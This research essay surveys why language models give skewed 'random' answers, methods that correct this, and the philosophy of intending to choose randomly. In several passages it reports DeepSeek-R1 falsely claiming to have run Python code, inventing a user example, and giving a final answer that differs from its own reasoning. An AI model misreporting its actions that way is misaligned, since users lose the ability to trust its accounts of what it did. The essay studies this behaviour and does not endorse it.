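$$H(c \mid \text{text}) = 0$$

The randomness in a model's answer comes from the sampler, whose draws leave a trace only in the tokens it picks. A choice can therefore exist before it is written only if it would be the same every time for the same text. A strong favourite meets this condition. Gemma-3-4B answers 17 with a probability of 99.96% for numbers up to 30, so its answer is practically fixed once it has read the prompt. A fair choice among a hundred numbers can't meet the condition, because its 6.64 bits of entropy must come from the sampler.

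The same distinction limits what Baldelli and colleagues prove about models that see only the public conversation. Their proof takes two secrets that both fit the game so far but require different answers to the next question. The model's input is the same in both cases, so its reply probabilities are too, and it can't be right for both. This rules out a secret that could have been different while the conversation stayed the same, but it doesn't rule out a host that always plays with the word "jazz", or one that computes its word from the wording of its first reply, which varies with sampling. Either host could work out its secret again at every turn without storing anything.

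A model with one strong favourite could therefore pass all the hidden-number tests, but models don't seem to use their favourite when the question takes another form. GPT-4o gave 7 in 97% of direct requests for a number from 1 to 10. In the hidden-number test, two of the three GPT-4o versions never answered yes to 7 or any other number. The third, from August 2024, answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, and in 89.5% at a temperature of 0.1.

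A probable reason is that a yes-or-no question calls for a different prediction. Huang and colleagues suggest that "no" is the typical reply to each guess at a number from 1 to 10, because any single guess is usually wrong. The network's strong tendency to write 7 when it has to name a number needn't affect its answer when asked whether the number is 7. The early commitment that experiments find inside the network is thus about the coming reply, not a stored fact that the network can use to answer every later question.

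The distinction also applies within a single reply, where part of a choice can exist before the rest. Once Qwen3-4B has written the 1 of 17, the sampler's draw has ruled out 23. The second digit is still undecided to the extent that the network divides its probability between 7 and 5.

### A written search for a random number

A reasoning model can make a choice before it answers by writing the choice down in its reasoning. Coronado-Blázquez read the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and found several recurring strategies for choosing a number. In more than 60% of cases, the model proposed calling a random number function in Python, and it often wrote that it had run the code, although it couldn't. In about as many cases, it imagined dice, coins or spinners, or picked a number by instinct. In about half, it turned the letters of a word into a number. It used the date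 or time in around 30% of cases, and about as often used personal details such as a birthday or telephone number, which it doesn't have.

One of the more elaborate methods used seven coin flips to produce a number $N$ from 0 to 127. If $N$ was at most 99, the answer was $N + 1$, and otherwise it was $N - 28$. The numbers from 72 to 99 each come up for two values of $N$, so they are twice as likely as the others, although the model wrote that each outcome gave a unique result. Even with real coins, the total variation distance from a uniform distribution would be about 0.16. The model also had to make up the flips, so they had the same kind of bias as any other sequence it writes.

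In one complete example of this search, the prompt asked in Spanish for a number from 1 to 100. The model first wrote, falsely, that the user had given 57 as an example. It considered 73, 24 and 89, then came to 42, which it called a common answer before moving on. It went through page numbers, piano keys, its shoe size and the atomic number of gold. It arrived at 43 as the supposed number of letters in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which has 35 letters, or 43 characters if spaces count. Later it reached 43 again by adding 17 and 26, which it said had both come up earlier, although 26 had not. It returned to 42, dismissed it as a possible cliché, considered 7 because it is lucky, and settled on 43.

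Writing this text partly makes the choice, because every candidate becomes part of the input for the following tokens. The sampler's draws along the way can also lead to a different number next time. But Coronado-Blázquez reports that the last number in the reasoning often differed from the number the model then gave as its answer. In those cases, the written choice existed before the answer, but the answer didn't follow it.

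### Recognising a reply that someone else began

A better test of self-report is to ask a model about something researchers can change without telling it. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then say whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. In five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. An opening about haggis, for example, is an acceptable reply to a request to think of a food, so the model couldn't have detected these prefills just by checking whether the reply was allowed.

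The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's question with those from a question about the prefilled topic, such as the request to describe haggis. The text stayed the same, but the probability of a "prefilled" verdict dropped below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. They also tested replies in which the model had chosen its own topic. When they substituted keys and values from a question about another topic, the model wrongly reported a prefill in all eight domains, although the point in the reply where they had to make the replacement varied.

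The replacement worked even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the stored entries only when it has to report on the answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the entries as the model's intention. A simpler reading is that the entries represent the question. After the replacement, they in effect represent a request to describe haggis, so an answer about haggis fits and an answer about pizza doesn't. The replacement shows that the verdict depends on how well the answer matches the question, but not that the entries contained a plan for a particular food.

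The verdicts before any replacement are harder to explain this way, since haggis and pizza both answer the open question. The network needs some information about which foods it would be likely to name in order to flag haggis. That information could be a plan or general knowledge that few speakers would think of haggis first.

There is separate evidence that tuned models respond differently to their own text. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, each model's next-token entropy was lowest on the answers it had written itself. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It partly depends on the probability the model assigns to each incoming token, which is highest for its own text. But when the researchers split the effect of the replaced entries into parts, the part related to token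 probability and entropy left the model's verdict unchanged. The model's stated verdict about a prefill thus depends on different information from the drop in entropy on its own text.

### Whether models foresee their own favourites

A model could identify the numbers it picks most often because it has some access to its own tendencies, or because its training data included claims that chatbots often pick 42 and people often pick 7. Models' unprompted remarks point mostly to the second explanation. Phi-4's notes contradict each other about whether its numbers were random, so they can't all be accurate reports of the same process, and they resemble sentences that are common in writing about computers.

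Similarly, nothing in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning goes beyond what a well-read person could have written, though one example can't show what information the model has. The reasoning describes 42 as a cliché and explains it as the well-known answer to life, the universe and everything, which is a joke from a novel by Douglas Adams. It describes 37 as lucky. It also proposes 73 and 47, which were among the most frequent answers in the same experiment, but doesn't mention that models choose them often.

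Researchers can test whether a model has access to information about itself, or is only reading evidence available to others, by comparing its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. According to Asvin G. and Lindsey, Binder and colleagues did this in 2024. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour and trained a stronger model on the same records of that behaviour. The first model made better predictions, which suggests that it had information about its own tendencies that the records didn't contain. However, the models needed training for the task, so the result shows what a model can learn to report, not whether it would answer a user correctly without that training.

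Favourite numbers would suit this kind of test because they differ between models trained on much the same text, such as GPT-4o (42) and Llama 3.3 (53). A model that relied on what people write about chatbots would probably predict 42 for itself, which would be correct for GPT-4o but not for Llama. If Llama predicted 53 for itself and the other models did not predict 53 for Llama, training text would be a poor explanation for Llama's correct prediction.

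Even then, a correct prediction might show very little. A model asked which number it would give may run the same computation as when it is asked for a number, and so write the one it gives most often. Predicting how often it gives that number would be harder, because a single run of that computation doesn't produce the frequency.

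## Prompts, seeds, tools and training that bring answers closer to the stated distribution

Attempts to fix a model's random choices can also show why those choices go wrong. If a model chooses fairly when given a random number, it could already use a source of randomness but lacked one. If further training makes it choose fairly without that help, the problem was in its weights rather than in how such networks work.

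### Random numbers from outside

In the simplest test of this kind, Gu and colleagues put a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 into the prompt and asked the model to make a choice. In one printed reply, Qwen3-32B used the number 0.6394 to choose from a list of seven colours. It multiplied the number by 7 to get 4.48, rounded down to 4, and counted from zero to reach purple, the fifth colour.

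Drawing from a normal distribution takes harder arithmetic. The model has to find the value with a given share of the distribution below it. For a share of 0.025, that value is 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. Qwen3-4B, the smallest version that produced evenly spread digits, failed at this, while the versions with 8 billion parameters or more succeeded. Gu and colleagues conclude that conversion can fail when the calculation is too complex.

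Like describing a distribution, converting a supplied number has one right answer, so the strong concentration that ruins a direct draw does no harm.

A supplied seed can also start a pseudo-random generator, a fixed calculation that turns one number into others that look random. Gu and colleagues gave models a seed and the code of such a generator, and had them work through the steps in their reasoning text without letting them run the code. For a digit from 0 to 9, Qwen3-1.7B got the generator's output right in only 21.3% of cases, compared with 92.6% for Qwen3-4B, 97.5% for Qwen3-8B and 94.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Occasional errors matter little, because a model that gets 97.5% of the outputs right can't shift their distribution by a total variation distance of more than 0.025.

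The models struggled with a generator for normal draws, which needs two random numbers for each result. By the second number, the intermediate values had grown very large, and the models made mistakes multiplying them. Even when the method works, each choice requires a long written calculation, which Gu and colleagues consider prohibitive for an agent that has to choose often.

Every call also needs a new seed, such as the number of the call plus a constant. When the prompt left the choice of seed to the model, it favoured certain seeds and the answers became skewed again. No generator can prevent this, because an answer computed from a seed $S$ by a fixed rule $f$ can't be more varied than the seed:

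$$H(f(S)) \le H(S)$$

A model that always starts from 42 ends at the same digit every time, however good the generator is.

### Running code

For a known distribution, the simple solution is to have ordinary software draw the sample. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models that they could write and run code for sampling, and the models consistently called Python's function for random integers, but the results were still wrong. The code usually set no seed, and the sandbox returned the same outputs from run to run, probably because it started from a fixed seed each time.

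The answers improved when the prompt also told the models to seed the generator differently on each run, for example from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro followed this instruction well, while Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the seeding code. Even when the code is correct, calls that run at almost the same moment may get the same seed. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so that each request continues one sequence instead of restarting it.

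Their prompt invited the models to use code, so the experiment doesn't show whether a current assistant with a code tool would run it when someone simply asks for a random number. There is some evidence that models associate such requests with code. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma-7B tended so strongly to answer with code that they added "Don't output code" to the prompt. But code in a reply is poor evidence that the model ran it, since DeepSeek-R1 often falsely claimed to have run code. Settling the question would require giving current models a working code tool, asking for a random number without mentioning the tool, and counting the tool calls.

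### Accepting or rejecting someone else's flips

Xiao and colleagues tried a method that leaves part of the random choice to the model. Rejection sampling is an old statistical technique for turning draws from an available distribution $Q$ into draws from a target $P$. It accepts each proposed value $x$ with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}, \qquad M = \max_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

and discards the rest. Suppose the target is 30% heads and the proposals come from a fair coin. The ratio $P/Q$ is 0.6 for heads and 1.4 for tails, so $M$ is 1.4. The procedure accepts heads with probability 0.6/1.4 = 3/7 and always accepts tails. Out of 14 proposals, it keeps on average 3 of the 7 heads and all 7 tails, which gives 3 heads in 10.

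In the "verbalized" version, a program flips a fair coin, and a prompt describes the target distribution, the coin and the result of the flip. The model replies T to accept the result or F to reject it. After a rejection, the program flips again. If the model accepts at the right rate, the program needs at most two flips on average for each one accepted.

Deciding whether to accept heads with probability 3/7 is itself a biased coin flip, which models do badly. The procedure still helps because the model's error affects only part of the result. If it accepts heads with probability $a$ and always accepts tails, the final share of heads is

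$$\frac{a}{1+a}$$

With $a$ = 3/7, the share of heads is 0.30. If the model's probability of accepting heads is 0.20 too high, the share rises to 0.39. A direct flip with the same error would give 0.50, so the procedure cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.09. Even a model that accepts every head would end at 0.50, whereas one that answers heads on every direct flip ends at 1. The procedure helps most when the target is near 50%. At exactly 50%, both acceptance probabilities are 1, so the model has no random decision to make. Near 0 or 100%, the procedure removes hardly any of the error.

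Xiao and colleagues tested 101 targets with 100 accepted flips each. Averaged over four wordings, Llama 3.1 70B's frequency of heads was off by 0.20 in direct flips and by 0.06 with the procedure. Even a perfect coin would be off by about 0.03 over 100 flips. The procedure also reduced the error in GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B.

Part of the gain came from the prompt's wording. When the proposed flip was always heads, so that the program supplied no randomness, Llama's acceptance rates missed their targets by 0.12, compared with 0.20 for direct flips. Its written reasoning usually left out $M$, which in the example would mean accepting heads with probability 0.6 instead of 3/7. Adding instructions to calculate the probability correctly raised the error to 0.18, close to that of direct flips. But with the same instructions, the full procedure had an error of 0.07, almost as low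 as without them. This supports the researchers' view that most of the improvement comes from the algorithm.

The procedure helps less when the target distribution is more complicated. When Llama drew the number of heads in five coin flips, the procedure lowered the average error only from 0.37 to 0.25.

### A string as the seed

All these repairs bring in a random number or a coin flip from outside the model. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) proposed a prompt that instead tells the model to write a random string and then compute its choice from that string. The model works out its own method, usually by adding up the characters' numeric codes and taking the remainder after a division.

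For a coin with 30% heads, the model could write a string, add up its character codes, divide the sum by 10 and answer heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. The codes for "q7Zk" are 113, 55, 90 and 107, which add up to 365. The remainder is 5, so the answer is tails. If the last character were h (code 104), the sum would be 362 and the remainder 2, so the answer would be heads.

The characters don't have to be evenly distributed. Take a fair coin that gives heads when the sum is odd, and suppose each character's code is even 80% of the time, independently of the others. One character would make a badly biased coin. The sum of $n$ codes is even with probability

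$$\frac{1 + 0.6^n}{2}$$

which is 68% for two characters and 50.3% for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar bound for choices among more options. They also prove that another kind of calculation, which gives characters different weights, can produce nearly even answers when the characters depend on one another, provided none is too predictable from those before it.

The randomness comes from the sampler, which draws each token of the string separately. If each character has one bit of entropy, a 20-character string has 20 bits, far more than the 6.64 needed to choose a number from 1 to 100. The model's usual preference for certain answers probably has little effect, because the model would have to predict the remainder while writing the string. The method fails across independent calls at temperature zero, because the model would write the same string and get the same answer each time.

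Misaki and Akiba tested five models with 100 calls per experiment and ten repetitions. These are Jensen–Shannon divergences from the target, where lower is better and 0.117 is the value for a 30/70 coin that always lands on the likelier side:

| Source of the answers | 30/70 coin, plain request | 30/70 coin, with string | Nine uneven options, plain request | Nine uneven options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
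| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.034 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.111 | 0.004 | 0.297 | 0.045 |
| o4-mini | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.110 | 0.002 | 0.261 | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.138 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary random number generator | 0.002 | – | 0.014 | – |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning, came close to the ordinary generator. The string made the result worse only for QwQ-32B's fair coin, where the flips were already nearly even without it, and the difference was small compared with the variation between repetitions.

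The GPT-4o result qualifies Jang and colleagues' argument that a step-by-step algorithm can't correct a skewed choice because the random decimal the model writes as part of it is also skewed. The size of such a decimal depends mostly on its first digit, so a bias in that one token largely determines the outcome, whereas a sum over a whole string depends on many tokens. The two studies used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that a written algorithm can work if it uses enough randomness from the sampler.

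Misaki and Akiba also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns. The programs, unlike the model, could see all earlier moves. In 100-game matches, the model's average score stayed near zero with the string method, as expected from a player who chooses evenly. It lost more when the prompt only told it to choose randomly.

The method fails if the model takes a shortcut. QwQ-32B sometimes used only the first character of its string, so any preference for that character carried over to the answer. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't carry out the calculation. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried the prompt on targets that included continuous distributions. They found it brittle, computationally demanding and less accurate than further training.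 The method's near-perfect scores in the table are for capable models and short lists of options.

### Varying the prompt

Surveys with simulated respondents need a separate answer from each persona, so asking once for the population's percentages isn't enough. Jang and colleagues kept the personas but randomly varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which gave 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions. On the 100 questions from Pew surveys, this reduced the error of GPT-4o's pooled answers by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, without additional calls. The error was still well above the 0.22 for written percentages.

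Two results suggest that the improvement was not only noise, although almost any added variety would reduce the error of answers that are too concentrated. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas correlated more strongly with the real differences (0.68, up from 0.57). In Qwen3-8B, the pooled answers moved closer to the distribution that the model described (a TV of 0.29) than to an even spread over the options (0.36). Changes in spacing, punctuation and the opening words of the prompt made practically no difference. Jang and colleagues leave open why reordering or rephrasing the question changes the answer of a model that otherwise repeats itself.

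Misaki and Akiba tested a similar fix on DeepSeek-R1, using 50 paraphrases and a shuffled list of options. It worked well when the options had equal chances, but less well when the chances were unequal. If a model always takes the first option, shuffling the list makes its choices even. Shuffling doesn't help if the model always takes the option with the highest stated percentage, regardless of its position. An option that should be chosen 70% of the time is then still chosen every time.

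### Training on whole distributions

Post-training had made the answers less even in all 15 pairs of models that Ansari compared, so more training might reverse the change. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned, to give random numbers from 1 to 10. Instead of one example answer, the training objective included every valid answer, weighted by its target probability $q(x)$:

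$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln \pi(x)$$

This loss is lowest when the model's answer distribution $\pi$ equals $q$. The entropy of Llama-2's answers rose from 1.07 to 2.29 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten numbers. A version trained on the ranges up to 10 and up to 100 also chose almost evenly from ranges that were not in its training data, such as 1 to 45.

Training also had this effect on choices other than numbers. After training on a sample of 200 baby names, Llama-2 produced 490 different names in 1,000 replies, up from 129, and most of its replies weren't names from the training sample. Models trained on five kinds of random choice, such as fruits, dates and African countries, also gave more varied answers on a sixth kind.

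Baldelli and colleagues extended this approach to 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained the models on 24 families of mathematical distributions and tested them on 12 others. One version of the training gave the models the correct probability of every possible next token, calculated in the same way as the probabilities for the first digit of a random number from 1 to 100 (0.12 for 1 and 0.11 for each other digit). The other version used only individual draws from the target distribution, many for each prompt, and needed about ten times as many updates.

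Both versions reduced the error on new families and new parameters, typically by a factor of two to four. The error was the average distance the model's values would have to move to match the target. With the same number of updates, the two versions did about equally well. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach sampling if the examples contain enough different answers to the same request. This fits the suspicion that examples with only one answer per request help cause the skew.

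The training also affected answers to requests such as naming a random city, which have no stated distribution or list of valid answers. With the version of the training that supplied token probabilities, the average share of different answers in 100 replies to the same prompt rose from 11% to 49% in Qwen3-14B and from 6% to 40% in Gemma-3-27B, but fell in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. Baldelli and colleagues see such requests as the main use for the training, because a random number generator is exact and takes less compute when somebody can write down the target distribution.

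The training sometimes weakened other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average estimated score under strict marking dropped from 0.49 to 0.32 with the token-probability version and to 0.41 with the version that used individual draws. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that practising short answers without reasoning made the models reason less. Across all the ability tests, several larger models improved, while most smaller ones got worse. The training could also break the format of replies. After training with token probabilities, GPT-OSS-20B placed the correct answers more evenly in the multiple-choice questions it wrote, but only 21% of those questions were usable, down from 100%.

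### Rewarding answers that are too rare

Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward that takes other replies into account. They drew a group of 64 replies to the same prompt and scored each one by

$$A = 2(q - p)$$

where $q$ is the target share of the reply's answer and $p$ is that answer's share among the other 63 replies. The score is positive for an answer that is too rare and negative for one that is too common.

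Suppose the target is a fair coin and 56 of the 64 replies are heads. For each heads reply, 55 of the other 63 replies are also heads, so $p$ is 0.873 and $A$ is −0.746. For each of the eight tails replies, 7 of the other 63 are also tails, so $p$ is 0.111 and $A$ is +0.778. The training method subtracts the group's mean score, −0.556, which leaves −0.190 for each heads reply and +1.333 for each tails reply, so the next update makes tails more likely. With 32 heads and 32 tails, all the scores would be equal, so subtracting the mean would leave zero.

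Leaving out the reply being scored removes a small bias toward repeating answers. The size of the score also matters, because if training used only its sign, an answer with a target of 0.1% would keep getting a positive score on average until the model gave it about 1.1% of the time. Giving every reply in a group the same score would provide no training signal, because subtracting the mean would reduce each score to zero. A version that compared the scores of four groups didn't reduce the typical error on the main training targets either.

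Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in about an hour on one GPU. Excluding one family of distributions with many rare outcomes, the median excess error (the total variation distance, or TV, minus that of a perfect sampler) fell by 79% on the training targets, from 0.477 to 0.101. It fell by 67% for new parameters of the same families and by 36% for five families absent from training. For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the target.

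On the unseen families, the new reward did better than training on whole distributions and cost far less in other abilities:

| Method | Median excess error, unseen families | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Instruction-following test (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on whole distributions | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
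| Reward for each reply | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training was more accurate on the training targets and on new parameters, so the choice of method depends partly on how much loss of other abilities is acceptable. The prompts for unseen families also listed the valid outcomes, which could have made the task easier, but three quarters of the improvement remained without the list.

In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on draws from urns and answers to opinion surveys, with the probabilities in the prompt. They then tested it without the probabilities, so it had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. The excess error was still 56 to 69% lower than before training, so the model had evidently learned more than how to act on written percentages. This run reduced the MMLU score by 2.1 points. Arabi and colleagues trained only this one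 small model, so it isn't clear how well the reward works on larger ones.

### Drawing an answer and computing one

The trained models are strong evidence against the idea that language models' architecture prevents them from choosing fairly. They keep the same basic design and kind of sampler, and they answer directly, without a seed or a written procedure. Zhang and colleagues made the choice among ten numbers almost perfectly even by training added weights equal to less than 0.1% of a model's parameters. A reduction of 36% on unfamiliar families is still far from a general ability to draw from any distribution on request.

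Success with a seed or a string shows that the model can follow a procedure whose result is random, which is different from sampling the answer directly from the stated distribution. A test could separate the two by stopping each reply just before the answer and letting it continue a hundred times. A model that had written "q7Zk" and calculated correctly would answer tails every time, because the string already determined the outcome. A model trained to flip the 30% coin directly would answer heads in about 30 of the hundred continuations.

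## What saying "I'll choose randomly" commits a speaker to

A teacher choosing which of ten pupils will present first might say "I'll choose randomly" and draw a name from a hat. Another might say the same and call out the first name that comes to mind. Whether both told the truth depends on what "randomly" means, and their honesty depends on what they intended.

### Three senses of "random"

In everyday speech, "random" describes outcomes that happen haphazardly, unpredictably or by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* treats these as three distinct notions. Under these notions, when a speaker has several options, "I'll choose randomly" could mean that every option is equally likely, that the person asking can't predict the answer, or that the choice is arbitrary, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one option over another.

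If the speaker means equal chances, the listener can rely on something definite. Under a principle that the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher David Lewis, someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no better information, should be exactly that confident in it. A listener who expects a fair number from 1 to 100 should therefore be 1% confident that it will be 42, and should think $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it is. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, so a listener who sold such tickets on its answers would lose $77 on each, on average. (If a request specifies unequal odds, such as 70 to 30, this sense requires those odds instead of equal ones.)

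Unpredictability depends on what the asker knows. Someone who always answers with the last two digits of their childhood phone number leaves nothing to chance, but a stranger couldn't guess the number. A fair coin toss is random, but anyone who has seen how the coin landed can predict the answer. A series of answers can also be predictable even when each answer is equally common, as with the draws from the bag of ten balls, and comparing neighbouring digits doesn't always reveal this. If someone writes the whole numbers in binary one after another, as 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, all strings of the same length are equally common in the long run, but anyone who knows the rule can work out every digit in advance.

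A speaker who answers 42 most of the time does not give the numbers equal chances. Anyone who has seen a few earlier answers can usually predict the next one, though 42 may surprise a person who asks only once. The choice can still be arbitrary, because arbitrariness depends on the speaker's reasons, not on how often the number comes up.

### Picking without a preference

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser analysed arbitrary selection in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". In their terms, people choose when they take an option because they prefer it to the others. They pick when they are indifferent among the options and take one anyway, as Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, gives the example of a guest offered a bowl of candies that all look the same. The guest may take only one, would rather have one than none, and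 has no preference among them.

A request for a random number is similar, although the numbers are not identical. In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew notes that people also pick when they know of differences that don't affect the options' value. For example, 37 is prime and 42 is not, but neither is a better answer when any number is allowed.

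Leibniz denied that anyone could choose between things that are "absolutely indifferent", since a choice needs a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of intention has trouble with the same cases. Davidson identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Michael Bratman objected that if this means "more desirable than any alternative", nobody could decide between two equally good options. If it means only "no less desirable", a person could intend both options while knowing that they exclude each other. Bratman's objection suggests that someone can intend to say 42 without ranking it above 37. Eugene Chislenko defends the stricter "more desirable" view and proposes that people let themselves drift until one option stands out, which is much like waiting for a number to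 come to mind.

*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) lists picking and randomizing as separate ways to decide when reasons don't settle the matter. "I'll choose randomly" could mean either. Picking is enough for an arbitrary choice, but a speaker who has promised equal chances needs to randomize.

Even randomizing involves some picking. Before tossing a coin to decide between two options, somebody has to assign one of them to heads, and as Jon Elster points out in one of the Tanner Lectures, another lottery can't settle this every time. The pick does no harm if the coin is fair, because each option has a chance of one half either way, but if the coin lands heads 85% of the time, the option assigned to heads has an 85% chance.

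### Whether a favourite is a preference

A speaker who gives 42 in 78 of 100 conversations may not prefer 42 to other numbers. Pettigrew describes a similar case, in which a shopper faced with a row of nearly identical soup cans decides always to take the left-hand one. The shopper adopts this rule because they are indifferent among the cans and want to avoid dithering, which any rule would let them do.

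A favourite can also have a cause that is not a reason. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes reasons from physical causes and psychological motives. A speaker may say 42 so often because it comes to mind more easily than other numbers, without ever treating that ease as a reason to say it. A stable favourite therefore doesn't by itself turn picking into choosing.

The speaker does choose the number if they say it because of one of its features. Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people settle on 7 because digits such as 0 and 5 seem too obvious. Someone who does this says 7 instead of 5 because 7 looks more random. The answer is then not random in any of the three senses, since 7 is more likely than the other digits, easier to guess and not arbitrary.

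A small reward could help distinguish these cases. Suppose the speaker gets a penny for naming any number except 42. An indifferent speaker now has a reason to pick another number. A speaker who still says 42 either values something about it or has a habit that the offer doesn't affect.

### Whether a speaker must expect to succeed

Almost anyone can intend to choose arbitrarily, because it is easy to do. Giving every option an equal chance is harder. Suppose a teacher wants each of ten pupils to have a 10% chance of being picked, but calls out a name instead of drawing one from a hat. The teacher unknowingly picks from the three pupils in the front row 60% of the time instead of 30%. The teacher is sincere but fails to give the pupils equal chances, and philosophers disagree about when such a person can be said to have intended them.

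Many hold that people who intend to do something believe that they will do it. Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. She also pointed out that people usually express an intention by saying "I am going to", which sounds like a statement of belief. Paul Grice noted that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it", which makes sense if intending to do something includes believing that you will. Gilbert Harman also defended this view.

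Davidson's counterexample is a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He may not know whether he is succeeding, only that he is trying, yet Davidson holds that he may be making the ten copies intentionally. Davidson set a weaker limit, that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible. The two views agree about some teachers and disagree about others:

| What the teacher believes about calling out names | If intending requires expecting success | On Davidson's view |
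|---|---|---|
| It gives equal chances | Can intend equal chances | Can intend equal chances |
| It may or may not give equal chances | Can intend only to try | Can intend equal chances |
| It can't give equal chances | Can't intend equal chances this way | Can't intend equal chances this way |

A teacher who has never thought about bias belongs in the first row. Neither view requires the belief to be true, so even a large bias doesn't show that the speaker didn't intend to be fair. But it follows from Anscombe's claim about knowledge that this teacher isn't giving equal chances intentionally, even if they intend to, because they can't know they are giving equal chances when they aren't.

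The views differ on a teacher who has read about human biases and doubts that their choices will be random. Harman and David Velleman would reply to Davidson that this teacher intends only to try. Critics question whether someone who tries and fails has acted as they intended. If the teacher had intended only to try, naming the front row 60% of the time would fulfil the intention, and the teacher would have no failure to regret. Kieran Setiya offers a compromise based on degrees of belief, in which forming an intention makes people more confident that they will succeed.

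Michael Thompson replies that the carbon copier does know he is making ten copies, because a person can be in the middle of doing something without completing it. This reply helps less with a spoken name, which takes about a second to say. The encyclopedia gives a closer parallel, someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn. They are still aiming for the shortest route, although they can no longer take it. The biased teacher likewise aims at equal chances but uses a method that doesn't provide them.

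### Plans and means

Bratman's account of intention centres on planning. An intention controls what a person does, tends to persist without being reconsidered, and leads the person to work out how to carry it out. It does not require believing that one will succeed. Someone who knows they are forgetful can intend to mail the bills on the way to work without believing that they will. On this account, "I'll choose randomly" is a partial plan, and the speaker still has to find a method.

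Bratman argues that intentions should be coherent, so a person who intends an end and believes that some means is necessary should also intend the means. A teacher who thinks that calling out names is fair enough meets this requirement. A teacher who believes that only a draw from a hat would be fair, has a hat within reach and calls out a name anyway violates it if they still intend equal chances. This doesn't prove that the teacher never had the intention, because the requirement concerns rationality and people can pursue their intentions irrationally. The teacher may also have given up on equal chances, which restores coherence just as well as using the hat.

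An intention can even cause the right result without the speaker achieving it intentionally. In an example from the literature on action, someone plans to shake as a signal to an accomplice, and the plan makes them so nervous that they shake. Similarly, if a teacher's worry about fairness made them blurt out names with exactly equal chances, they would get the result they intended, but by accident.

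### False promises, failed attempts and stock phrases

"I'll choose randomly" can be a promise, a description of what the speaker expects to do, or a phrase said out of habit, and the words alone don't show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a similar example, "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, an order or a threat.

If "I'll choose randomly" is a promise, John Searle's sincerity condition requires the speaker to intend to choose randomly. A teacher who says it after deciding which pupil to name makes an insincere promise. Searle still counts this as a promise, though critics disagree. On his view, the pupils can complain that the teacher broke a promise as well as lied.

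A teacher who tries to be fair but favours the front row meets the sincerity condition, even though the attempt fails. In *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising*, Mendoza argues that sincere promises can be defective because intending to do something doesn't guarantee being able to do it.

People can mistakenly describe their choices as random without ever having tried to give each option an equal chance. A teacher who says "I choose randomly" about a long-standing habit may be reporting how they think they select pupils. The report is sincere if the teacher believes it. If it is wrong, the teacher has made a factual error about themselves.

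Someone who says "I'll choose randomly" as a stock phrase may neither intend to choose randomly nor believe that they will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on speech acts gives the example of someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in their sleep, which doesn't count as a promise. People can also say "I'll just pick one at random" while awake with as little thought as "let me see". But listeners may reasonably rely on what they say. A raffle organiser who said "we'll draw a winner at random" and then rigged the draw couldn't escape blame by calling the phrase a figure of speech.

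### What one answer can show

All four kinds of speaker could give the same answer as a speaker who keeps the promise. The encyclopedia's entry on chance explains that whether a coin landed heads by chance depends on how it got there. It did if someone tossed it normally, but not if someone placed it heads up, even though the coin looks the same either way. A promise of equal chances is also about the process, so no single answer can confirm or refute it.

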